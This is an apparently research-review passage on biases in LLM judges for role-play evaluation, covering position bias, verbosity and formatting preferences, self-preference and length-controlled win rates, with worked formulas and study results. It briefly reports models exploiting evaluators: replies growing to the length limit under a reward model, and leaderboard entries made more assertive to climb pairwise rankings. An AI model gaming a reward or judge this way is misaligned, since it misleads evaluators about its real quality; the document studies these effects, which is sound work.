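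The measure of success was the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores, which is 1 when the two sets of scores fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Scoring the replies together raised the correlation by 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for GPT-4o and 15% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A 25% rise would, for example, take a correlation from 0.40 to 0.50. All three judges improved, which is encouraging, but they scored the same 250 replies, so something unusual about those replies could have affected all three results.

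The experiment supports CPO's way of scoring replies more directly than it supports CharacterArena, where the judge compares two whole conversations. Five short replies to the same message are easy to compare, but two conversations of 31 messages may have little in common beyond their opening. The judges in the experiment also still gave scores, so their results suggest that seeing the alternatives improves scores but don't establish that picking a winner works better than scoring.

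Group size may also matter. A judge that sees five replies can calibrate against a range of quality instead of a single rival. But the other replies in a larger group can distort how the judge compares any two. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank groups of three replies, then replaced one reply in each group. The other two replies swapped places in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and on where the replaced reply appeared.

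Ye and colleagues also don't state whether their human raters saw the five replies together. If they did, some of the improvement may have come from showing the judge what the humans saw. A closer test of CharacterArena would have a judge both score and compare the same complete conversations, then check each method against human verdicts. Ye and colleagues checked only the comparisons this way.

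### What comparison costs

Ten models make 45 pairs. At 50 comparisons per pair, the judge makes 2,250 judgments. Scoring 50 conversations from each model would take 500 judgments, each on one transcript instead of two.

Generating the conversations can take even more computation. Because CharacterArena uses two new conversations for each comparison, 2,250 comparisons need 4,500 conversations, or 135,000 generated messages at 30 per conversation. The scoring design needs 15,000 messages. An evaluator could instead run every model through the same 50 scenes once and reuse those 500 conversations for all the comparisons. The judge would still have to make 2,250 comparisons, and one unusually good or bad conversation would affect all nine of a model's win rates.

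The extra judgments provide more evidence, since each model takes part in 450 comparisons instead of receiving 50 scores. But adding an eleventh model would require 500 new comparisons, while scoring it would require only 50 new scores.

Leaving out some pairings saves money. Zhang and colleagues had to rank eight answers to each query during training, and comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons. They tried a knockout tournament instead. The judge first compares one answer, the reference, with the other seven to produce a rough order. The tournament then pairs strong answers with weak ones, so that the best don't eliminate each other early. This takes 14 comparisons in total. The model trained this way won 32.5% of its comparisons with a baseline, while the model trained with all 28 won 32.9%. Ranking the answers only against the reference took 7 comparisons but lowered the win rate to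 27.8%. A knockout works well for choosing good answers, but it would leave many cells of a win-rate matrix empty.

### When to compare and when to score

Comparison is better than scoring when quality is a matter of taste, the outputs are close in quality and the judge is strong. One example is judging which of two portrayals of the Monkey King is more fun to talk to. The evaluator also needs enough scenes for random verdicts to even out, and some assurance that neither model has a superficial habit the judge favors.

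Scoring is better for requirements that a judge can check one conversation at a time, such as whether the character contradicts an earlier event or mentions a telephone in ancient China. Two conversations will often do equally well on such a check, and a judge that rarely declares ties may report a difference that doesn't exist. Scoring also suits weak judges, large numbers of models and leaderboards that developers have a reason to game. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard more assertive, those models climbed sharply in rankings based on comparisons and moved much less in rankings based on scores. A developer deciding whether a model is good enough to release also needs an absolute standard, because a model can win every comparison if its opponents are poor.

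Role-play involves both taste and checkable requirements, so a version of PREPAIR might suit it. The judge would list each conversation's contradictions and breaks in character before seeing the other conversation, then receive both lists along with the two transcripts. If ten models each played the same 50 scenes once, this would add 500 calls to the 2,250 comparisons.

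## Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an output because it comes first or second. Suppose DeepSeek-R1, as the judge, prefers conversation A, in which Sun Wukong builds a mystery around the user's mark, to conversation B, in which he picks a fight. The evaluator then swaps the transcripts, so that the fight becomes A and the mystery becomes B. If the judge answers "A" again, it has now chosen the fight, and its verdict depends on the order.

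### Telling bias from noise

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a judge can contradict itself even when the prompt hasn't changed, and one reversal doesn't prove position bias. An evaluator can measure this noise by repeating the comparison in the same order, then swap the order to see how much position adds. If a judge contradicts itself on 5% of pairs when the order stays the same and on 25% when it changes, order accounts for roughly 20 percentage points. A judge that picks at random contradicts itself on 50% of pairs whether or not the order changes.

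At temperature 0, repeated runs are nearly identical, so noise can't explain many reversals. But if the judge has almost no preference between two conversations, any small change to the prompt could reverse the verdict, including swapping the transcripts. Over many pairs, these reversals should favour the first slot about as often as the second, whereas a judge biased toward one slot will favour that slot much more often.

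In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) separately measured noise, reversals and the direction of those reversals for 15 judges, in over 150,000 evaluations. To measure noise, they gave each judge the same prompt three times and calculated its repetition stability, which is the share of answers that match the judge's most common answer to that prompt, averaged over prompts. A judge flipping a coin between two options would score 0.75 on average.

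Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same output after a swap. Preference fairness then shows which slot benefits from the inconsistent verdicts. The published formula looks complicated, but for two outputs and no ties it simplifies to this:

preference fairness = (pairs on which the second slot wins in both orders − pairs on which the first slot wins in both orders) ÷ all pairs

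Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the same output both times on 70 pairs, the second slot both times on 24 and the first slot both times on 6. Its position consistency is 0.70 and its preference fairness is 0.18. A positive fairness score means the judge favors the second slot, and a negative score means it favors the first. The score can be 0 even when the judge reverses often, because 15 reversals in each direction cancel out.

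Shi and colleagues tested the judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks. On each, the judges compared many models' answers with one fixed baseline. Four of the judges had these scores:

| Judge | Benchmark | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MT-Bench | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| | DevBench | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
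| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| | DevBench | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MT-Bench | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| | DevBench | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | MT-Bench | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| | DevBench | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

All four judges were stable when the order stayed the same, so noise explains few of their reversals. Claude 3 Haiku's scores on DevBench imply that it picked the second response in both orders for about three quarters of the pairs. It was much less biased on MT-Bench, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was balanced on one benchmark but not on the other. A judge that passes a position test on general questions may therefore fail one on role-play.

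### Close pairs are the most vulnerable

Shi and colleagues found that position bias varied with the judge, the task and the models being compared, but little with the length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt. Judges were most consistent when one model was clearly better or worse than the baseline, and least consistent when the two were close.

Some of this last correlation comes from how they measured closeness. They treated two models as close if the win rate was near 50%, and they counted every inconsistent pair as half a win for each side. A judge that always chose the first slot would therefore give every model exactly 50%, making them all look equally good.

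Other evidence supports the same conclusion and doesn't have this problem. An earlier study cited by Shi and colleagues measured the gap in quality with separate scores and also found more reversals when the gap was small. Mazur (2026) had judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, so that the pairs would be close in quality. The median judge reversed its choice in 45% of the pairs on which it picked a winner, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%.

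Role-play evaluations often involve closely matched models, because developers often compare two versions of the same model. CharacterArena's comparison of CPO with GRPO is one example, so the order in which the judge sees the responses probably decides more verdicts there than when Claude 3.7 Sonnet is compared with a much weaker model.

More candidates can make the problem worse. When Shi and colleagues asked models to pick the best of three answers instead of the better of two, GPT-3.5's position consistency on MT-Bench fell from 0.70 to 0.34, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.76 to 0.68. The order of the 16 replies could also affect the scores CPO's reward model gives them.

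### A possible cause inside the model

Most language models use causal attention, which means they process each word using earlier words but not later ones. A judge can therefore use the first conversation when processing the second, but not the second when processing the first. Position encoding, which marks where each word is in the text, can add to this asymmetry by giving nearby words more weight than distant ones. The judge writes its verdict after both conversations, so the second may get more weight because it is nearer.

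*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to remove the asymmetry without retraining. The two texts can attend to each other, and the model's attention values, rather than the prompt, determine their order. The method improved judgments of paired reasoning answers by 8 to 10 percentage points, which suggests that the way models process order causes at least part of the bias.

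The explanation doesn't predict which slot a given judge will favour. GPT-4o leaned towards the first slot on both of Shi and colleagues' benchmarks, and Claude 3 Haiku towards the second. Perhaps causal attention and position encoding bias a judge towards different slots, and training determines which effect is stronger. Changing a model's attention also requires access to its internals, so evaluators can't apply this remedy to closed models.

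### Recent measurements disagree

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges at temperature 0, across three benchmarks and several kinds of test. Their main figures for position bias come from MT-Bench, which has 2,391 pairs. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfectly balanced, at 0.002. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.192, which means one slot won about 69% of the time.

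They also measured how reliably 16 of the judges repeated their verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 despite a position bias of 0.125. An evaluator who tested them only by repeating the same prompts would have thought both were excellent judges.

Harder questions usually made the judges more sensitive to order. The median judge reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's reversal rate rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more consistent. DeepSeek V3.2, which Li and colleagues used for their pairwise check of MemRole, had the third-largest position bias of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, at 0.094. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2 and several other models, so these results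 may not apply to judges that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, found much larger differences between judges. Three models compared summaries of the same news article in both orders and answered with a single letter, with ties allowed. The results appear to cover 1,000 pairs:

| Judge | Pairs on which order changed the verdict | Second slot won both times | First slot won both times | Second slot's share of these wins |
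|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | 99.9% |

In the remaining cases, the judge presumably declared a tie in one order only. The last column leaves out every pair on which order made no difference, so it shows the direction of the bias but not how common it is. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 64% is large but comes from only 106 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates each judge's preference for a slot. Their estimates imply that, for two equally good summaries, the second slot would win about 55% of decided verdicts with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 76% with GPT-4o-mini and 99% with Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's estimated preference is close enough to zero that the judge may have no bias.

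*RP-Bench*, a role-play benchmark, provides the measurement closest in subject to CharacterArena. An LLM judge made 168 pairwise comparisons, then repeated them with the order within each pair swapped. Its verdict changed on 64% of the pairs.

How alarming the 64% figure is depends on whether the judge could declare a tie. With only two options, a judge choosing at random would change its verdict on 50% of pairs, and 64% of 168 pairs is too high to be chance. If ties were allowed, a judge choosing at random among the three options would change its verdict on 67%. The RP-Bench leaderboard doesn't give the tie rule or name the judge for this test, and it reports no repeats in the same order. The 64% therefore shows that single verdicts were unreliable, but not how much of the unreliability came from position.

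Soumik (2026), in a paper also called *Judging the Judges*, concluded the opposite. Soumik measured position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges and called it negligible.

### Why the results differ

Soumik's and Mazur's results probably differ mainly because they used different kinds of pairs. Soumik's figure comes from 50 pairs of identical responses, and the judges could declare a tie. A tie is the obvious correct answer if a judge detects the repetition, so this test only identifies judges that pick a slot even when there is nothing to compare. Mazur's edited stories were also very similar, but they differed enough to give the judge something to choose between.

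Soumik found a larger effect on ordinary MT-Bench pairs. When Soumik ran both orders and counted disagreements as ties, GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 4% to 17%, so order changed a good number of verdicts. Soumik calls this position sensitivity and uses "position bias" only for a consistent preference for one slot.

The studies also use different scales. Soumik subtracts the second slot's share of verdicts from the first slot's, whereas Norman and colleagues measure how far the first slot's share is from 50%. Without ties, a judge that picks the first slot 60% of the time scores 0.20 on Soumik's scale and 0.10 on theirs. Reversals in opposite directions can cancel out on both scales, but the reversal rates from Mazur and *RP-Bench* count every reversal.

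Even these conversions are approximate. Norman and colleagues report a bias of 0.057 for Llama 3.3 70B, which should mean that at least 11% of its verdicts reverse, but they report 7.7%. They probably handled ties differently in the two figures.

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different judges, but the same judge can also look fair in one study and biased in another:

| Judge | Smaller effect | Larger effect |
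|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 points from an even split on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | Second slot won both times on 794 of about 1,000 pairs of summaries (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | At most 0.04 on identical responses (Soumik) | 12.5 points from an even split on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 points from an even split on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | 66% of decided verdicts reversed on edited stories (Mazur) |

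Position bias therefore depends on the combination of judge, prompt and pairs. None of these studies measured the position bias of the full DeepSeek-R1 on pairs of long role-play conversations, and results for other judges on other tasks don't predict it well.

### What position bias does to a win rate

Suppose order alone decides a share *L* of the pairs, and the evaluator assigns the order at random. Each model will win about half of those pairs. If the better model wins a share *p* of the others, its win rate will be:

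observed win rate = (1 − *L*)*p* + *L*/2

If *L* is 64%, as the reversals in *RP-Bench* might suggest, and the better model wins 80% of the other pairs, its observed win rate is 0.36 × 0.80 + 0.32, or about 61%. The better model still comes out ahead on average, but its lead looks much smaller and is harder to detect. With 50 scenes, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 7 points, so a result of 61% could easily be chance, whereas 80% could not.

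The formula also works backwards. A model can't win more than 100% of the pairs that order doesn't decide, so a high win rate limits how large *L* can be. An observed 94% means that *L* is at most 12%. The table shows what different values of *L* would imply for some of the win rates from CharacterArena comparisons:

| Observed win rate | *p* if *L* is 20% | *p* if *L* is 40% | Largest possible *L* |
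|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (CPO over GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B) | 60% | 63% | 84% |
| 68% (CPO over GRPO, the other two models) | 73% | 80% | 64% |
| 75% (CPO over SFT, Qwen2.5-7B) | 81% | 92% | 50% |
| 94% (AdaMARP's model over the original Qwen) | Impossible | Impossible | 12% |

These limits assume that the order was random, that ties were absent or split, and that the observed win rates are exact. The last assumption is generous, because the 94% comes from 100 scenes and the true rate could plausibly be 88%, which would allow an *L* of 24%. The formula also assumes that order either decides a pair or has no effect on it, while a real judge may only lean towards one slot. It doesn't matter which slot the judge favours, because a random order gives each model an equal chance of getting it.

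CharacterArena's most one-sided results put a limit on DeepSeek-R1's position bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won all 50 of its comparisons with Doubao. If order had decided 12% of them, Claude would have had only about a 5% chance of winning all 50. But these models differed widely in performance, which is when order should matter least. CPO and GRPO are much closer, and a 58% win rate is consistent with almost any amount of position bias.

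### Remedies

CharacterArena's random order is far better than a fixed one. In the example with an *L* of 64%, a fixed order would give the better model a win rate of 93% or 29%, depending on its position, while a random order gives 61% on average.

A random order doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable, and it doesn't reveal how many of them depended on order. It can also favour one model by chance. In 50 scenes, one model may get the better slot 30 times, which would add about 6 points to its win rate if *L* were 64%. Giving each model the first slot exactly 25 times would prevent this without adding comparisons.

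Judging each pair in both orders and counting a disagreement as a tie shows how many verdicts depend on order. It doubles the calls to the judge but needs no new conversations. If each tie counts as half a win, the expected win rate is the same 61% that a random order gives, but with less noise. Dropping the ties recovers the 80%, but only for the pairs on which the judge was consistent. Those pairs are probably less close than the rest, so 80% may exaggerate the gap between the models.

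Soumik's results show how much the treatment of ties can matter. On MT-Bench, where 24% of the human labels are ties, judging both orders raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with humans from 63.5% to 68.2%. The other four judges improved by 3 points or less. On LLMBar, where one response is always better, agreement fell for all five judges, and GPT-4o's dropped from 73.4% to 62.3%. This drop doesn't mean that GPT-4o became a worse judge, because a tie always counts as wrong on LLMBar, while a single run is right about half the time when order decides the verdict.

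Having the judge reason first, as CharacterArena does, doesn't reliably remove position bias. Soumik also ran both orders with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on several criteria. Four of the five judges had at least as many ties with this prompt as with the simple prompt run in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4's ties fell from 33% to 12%, but reasoning also made it declare far fewer ties in a single order, so the drop doesn't show that it became less sensitive to position.

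A statistical model can instead estimate the effect of order and remove it. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, do this by adding an order term to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength number and predicts win rates from the differences:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B ± *b*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Each judge has its own *b*, which the formula adds if A comes first and subtracts if A comes second. Suppose A is 2 points stronger than B and *b* is 1. A wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second, an average of 84%. Without *b*, A would win 88% of the time. Averaging the two orders therefore understates A's lead, so Cai and colleagues remove *b* before they rank the models. Their formula also fits the finding that order affects close pairs most, because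 the same *b* changes the win rate most when two models are equally strong.

The evaluator can't estimate *b* from every set of comparisons. If A always comes first against B and usually wins, either strength or position could explain it. Comparing the two models in both orders separates the two effects, even if the orders occur in different scenes. A circle of comparisons can also separate them. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the winner always came first, position, but no set of strengths, could explain the results.

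Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, with every comparison made in both orders. They tested the method on five order-sensitive judges by keeping mostly comparisons in one order, with only 5% swapped. Rankings that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while those with an order term stayed about as accurate. The method assumes that a judge's *b* is the same for every pair. Shi and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, since the same judge could favour different slots on different tasks. The formula also does not allow for ties.

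| Remedy | Calls to the judge per pair | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | A lasting advantage for either model | Win rates too close to 50%, and no measure of how often order decides |
| Both orders, disagreement is a tie | 2 | Wins that depend on order | Many ties, whose treatment changes the win rate |
| Order term in a statistical model | 1 or 2 | The judge's average preference for a slot | Preferences that vary between scenes or tasks |

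CharacterArena could add an order term without any extra calls to the judge. Over 50 scenes in random order, two models will almost certainly meet in both orders, so Ye and colleagues would only need to record which transcript came first. Even a simple count over the 51 published pairings, about 2,550 verdicts, would measure the first slot's share of wins to within about 2 percentage points. The published matrices don't include the order, so readers can't do this themselves.

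A count would miss reversals that cancel out. The evaluators could find those by rerunning the judge on a random sample of existing pairs with the transcripts swapped. A sample of 200 would estimate the share of reversals to within about 7 percentage points. Drawing it from close contests, such as CPO against GRPO, would test the judge where position bias is most likely.

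## Length, format and the judge's own style

A judge can give the same verdict when two transcripts swap places and still choose the longer one every time. A bias toward length is harder to detect than position bias because the order of the transcripts has nothing to do with their quality, whereas a longer conversation may contain more story and so be better.

### When a preference is a bias

Suppose Sun Wukong taps the mark on the user's wrist and says, "I carved this under the mountain." One model continues, "Yes, under the mountain, with my own hand, I carved that very mark." Another continues, "I carved only two, and the other is on my old jailer's wrist." Both continuations add thirteen words, but the first repeats what the user already knows, while the second gives the user a reason to ask about the jailer.

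A judge may prefer a longer response because its content is better, or because of verbosity bias, the tendency to favour longer output beyond what its content merits. If longer conversations usually win, either explanation could be right.

To tell whether a judge prefers longer responses for their length or their quality, an evaluator can hold the content fixed and change only the length, or compare the judge's verdicts with independent labels for the same pairs, usually from human readers. Neither method is perfect. Padding also makes a text duller, so a fair judge should prefer the shorter version rather than call a tie. Human readers may also be impressed by length.

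### The evidence on length

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges prefer a longer answer when the content is the same. They took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded items in front of the originals, so that a list of five points became a list of ten that made each point twice. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because evaluators no longer use those judges and few models pad so crudely.

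Soumik used subtler padding by instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash to elaborate on 50 answers without adding new facts, which raised their average length from 64 words to 178. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the longer text minus the share on which it picks the shorter one. If there are no ties, a score of +0.44 means the judge picks the longer text 72% of the time.

Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench instead. They calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict, and for all 21 judges it was below 0.011. Their judges include all five of Soumik's:

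| Judge | Bias score on padded pairs | Correlation on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

The two columns use different units, so +0.44 and 0.001 can't be compared directly, but the columns support different conclusions about Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

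The main reason is probably that ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length. If a judge is biased towards long answers, but the longer answer in each pair tends to ramble, the two effects could offset each other and leave the correlation close to zero. If the longer answers were usually more thorough, even an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation. A correlation on ordinary pairs therefore can't separate bias from quality unless the analysis also includes independent labels.

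The prompts differed too. Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions and switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could. They warn against assuming that verbosity bias is also gone under other instructions or on other tasks. Soumik's results support this warning. When the prompt called for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, including completeness, four of the five judges shifted toward longer text. GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4 from −0.12 to +0.14. CharacterArena's prompt also calls for an analysis first and includes a long checklist.

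Soumik's figures are rough, though. With 50 pairs and no ties, the standard error is about 0.14, so the scores for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no preference. In 16 of the pairs, about a third of the sample, the version meant to be longer came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept those pairs and counted whichever text was longer, which in these cases was the original.

Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4o and Claude chose it for its content rather than its length, since they showed no clear preference for padding. It is weaker evidence about Llama and the Gemini models, because a judge that favored longer text would also choose the complete answer.

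The padded pairs are the more relevant test for a developer who wants to know whether padding would raise a model's win rate. Their results suggest that the effect depends on the judge and its instructions, but neither study tested DeepSeek-R1 or long role-play conversations.

### Formatting can matter more than length

Soumik's judges reacted more strongly to formatting. Each pair had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which uses symbols to produce headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges compared every pair in both orders. On the same scale as before, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 in favour of Markdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10.

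Headings and bullet points can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik compared the judges' verdicts with human ones. Two people, one of them Soumik, read 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The two readers agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests that formatting made little difference to them. Two readers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the gap between them and most of the judges is large.

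The preference was much weaker in creative writing, the topic closest to role-play:

| Judge | Mathematics and reasoning | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Each figure comes from only ten questions, so the exact values mean little. CharacterArena also limits this kind of formatting, because each reply must fit on one line and the judge prompt lists line breaks as one of the faults that disrupt the scene. Models can still differ in how much action and thought they add in parentheses.

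### Long replies in role-play

Ye and colleagues noticed a length problem in their own results. Their DPO models wrote replies that averaged 128 tokens, the maximum allowed, and did well on CharacterEval and CharacterBench. Ye and colleagues suspected that the scoring models in those benchmarks favoured long replies. The same models did badly in CharacterArena:

| | CPO | DPO, separate scores | DPO, group scores |
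|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CharacterEval | 3.36 | 3.29 | 3.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CharacterBench | 3.49 | 3.47 | 3.54 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, CharacterEval | 3.20 | 3.44 | 3.49 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, CharacterBench | 3.36 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| CPO's win rate in CharacterArena, Qwen2.5-7B | – | 88% | 67% |
| CPO's win rate in CharacterArena, LLaMA-3-8B | – | 72% | 66% |

DPO scores higher than CPO in six of the eight benchmark comparisons but loses all four contests in CharacterArena. Length can't fully explain the benchmark scores, since one of the two Qwen DPO models scores slightly below CPO on both benchmarks.

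If the DPO models wrote equally long replies in CharacterArena, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the longer conversations in every contest. This is the best available evidence that length alone doesn't win there. It doesn't rule out a preference for length, because CPO's conversations may have been good enough to win despite being shorter. Many of the long replies may also have had the obvious defect of stopping mid-sentence, since nearly every reply must reach the length limit for the average to equal it.

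CharacterArena's judge prompt gives no instruction about length, and it rewards sensory detail, which makes replies longer. A judge that followed the prompt would reward the line about the jailer and penalize the line that repeats itself, but would have no reason to penalize a reply for being too long for a chat.

The reward prompt does include such an objection, but it apparently wasn't enough, because replies grew to the limit within a few steps when Ye and colleagues trained without the separate length penalty. If the objection was in the prompt during that run, the reward model must have kept giving longer replies higher scores. Adding the same sentence to the judge prompt might therefore have little effect.

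CPO and GRPO used the same length settings in training, so a difference in reply length is less likely to explain CPO's wins over GRPO than CPO's losses to DPO on the outside benchmarks. Publishing each model's average reply length beside the win-rate matrix would let readers check how much the lengths differed.

### When the models write in different formats

The rival models in *AdaMARP*, named after their training datasets, leave out different amounts of the required format. BeyondDialogue writes only speech, Crab writes speech and actions, and CoSER writes speech, actions and thoughts.

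Among the models built on Qwen, those with richer formats win more often. CoSER beats Crab 65% of the time and BeyondDialogue 72% of the time, while Crab beats BeyondDialogue 52% of the time. The original Qwen model, which also describes the surroundings when the prompt asks for it, beats these three 77%, 88% and 93% of the time. The paper's model beats all of them.

*AdaMARP*'s own benchmark ranks the original Qwen model and its three rivals in the same order, so it doesn't show whether format or skill explains the wins. The pattern also has exceptions. The paper's model beats CoSER 99% of the time but Crab only 84%, and Crab narrowly beats CoSER when both are built on Llama.

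The 94% win rate over the original Qwen model is the most informative of these results, because both models write in the same format. Human readers also preferred the trained model in that comparison, though by a smaller margin.

An evaluator could measure the effect of format by editing transcripts to remove the special brackets around descriptions of the surroundings while keeping the information in them. The information could also move into a character's speech, so that Sun Wukong mentions that the orchard gate is now locked. If the verdicts changed often after these edits, much of the win rate would come from presentation. Deleting the descriptions entirely would be a less fair test because it would also remove some of the plot.

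### Length-controlled win rates

When the transcripts already exist, an evaluator can adjust for length statistically. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares models' answers to general instructions with a fixed baseline's answers. The method fits a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts partly from length, then uses it to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

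A simplified version looks like this:

log-odds that A beats B = *s* + *c* × *d*

Here *s* is A's advantage at equal length, *c* is the effect of length on the judge, and *d* is the difference in length. The method scales *d* so that it stays between −1 and 1, because an answer that is already much longer gains little from being even longer. The full version also includes a term for how hard each instruction is.

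Suppose A and B play 200 scenes. A's conversation is much longer than B's in 160 of them (*d* close to 1), and A wins 112 of those (70%). A's conversation is much shorter in the other 40 (*d* close to −1), and A wins 18 of those (45%). A's raw win rate is 130 out of 200 (65%).

A 70% chance of winning is a log-odds of 0.85, and a 45% chance is −0.20. Therefore *s* + *c* = 0.85 and *s* − *c* = −0.20, so *s* = 0.32 and *c* = 0.52. At equal length, *d* is 0 and the log-odds equal *s*, so the length-controlled win rate is 58%. A still leads, but nearly half of its lead over 50% was associated with length.

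The adjusted figure is less certain than the raw one because it depends heavily on the few scenes in which A wrote less. In this example, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 66%. With CharacterArena's 50 scenes and the same proportions, it would run from about 40% to 74%. If A always wrote more than B by a similar amount, the data couldn't separate *s* from *c*. Estimating one value of *c* from all the pairs in a win-rate matrix would help if length affects the judge similarly in each pair.

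On AlpacaEval, the length adjustment made it harder to raise a score by writing more. When Dubois and colleagues asked the same GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

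The objection is that the regression can't distinguish between the reasons longer answers win. If A's longer conversations contain an extra plot twist and the judge favors A for the twist, *c* includes that effect and the adjustment removes it. The predicted win rate then describes a version of A that writes less but keeps all of its other qualities. This may be a reasonable approximation for general questions, where extra length is often padding, but in role-play some of the extra length is part of the story.

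Reporting both the raw and the length-adjusted win rates is safer than reporting only one. If a model wins 65% before the adjustment and 64% after it, its lead barely depends on length. If the adjusted rate is 50%, someone should read the long conversations to find out what the extra words contain. Evaluators can also give all the models the same length target, which tests how well they use limited space.

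### Self-preference

A judge may also favour a style because it is the judge's own. Self-preference is the tendency to favour one's own outputs, or those of related models, more than their quality merits. A strong model may write the better conversation and correctly pick it, so a judge's choice of its own output does not by itself show self-preference.

Suppose DeepSeek-R1 compared its own role-play with GPT-4o's and chose its own 70% of the time. If human readers also chose DeepSeek-R1's conversations 70% of the time, there would be no sign of self-preference, but if they chose them 50% of the time, the 20-point gap would need explaining. An unrelated LLM should then judge the same pairs, because LLM judges in general might differ from humans in the same way.

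*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be marked right or wrong without relying on human taste. Much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were correct. But when a strong model had answered wrongly, it was especially likely to prefer its wrong answer. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced this problem, which is mildly encouraging for a reasoning judge such as DeepSeek-R1. Role-play has no answer key, so the result may not carry over.

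Other studies also found that self-preference differs between judges. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to adjust for quality and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs and those of related models too highly. Soumik found no consistent tendency for judges to favour their own family in 50 pairs of answers by Gemini and Claude, but the answers in those pairs may have differed in quality, so this isn't a clean test. Soumik also cites a 2026 study by Yang, Qiu and colleagues, which found that self-preference was not strongly related to a judge's ability. Choosing a more capable judge therefore may not remove it.

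*AdaMARP* offers some evidence from role-play, because four of the models that played characters also served as judges. They scored complete conversations from 0 to 10:

| Model playing the character | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-5-Chat as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Doubao as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.13 | 8.78 | 8.53 | 7.65 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 8.15 | 9.10 | 9.32 | 7.92 |
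| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.07 | 9.01 | 9.12 | 7.81 |
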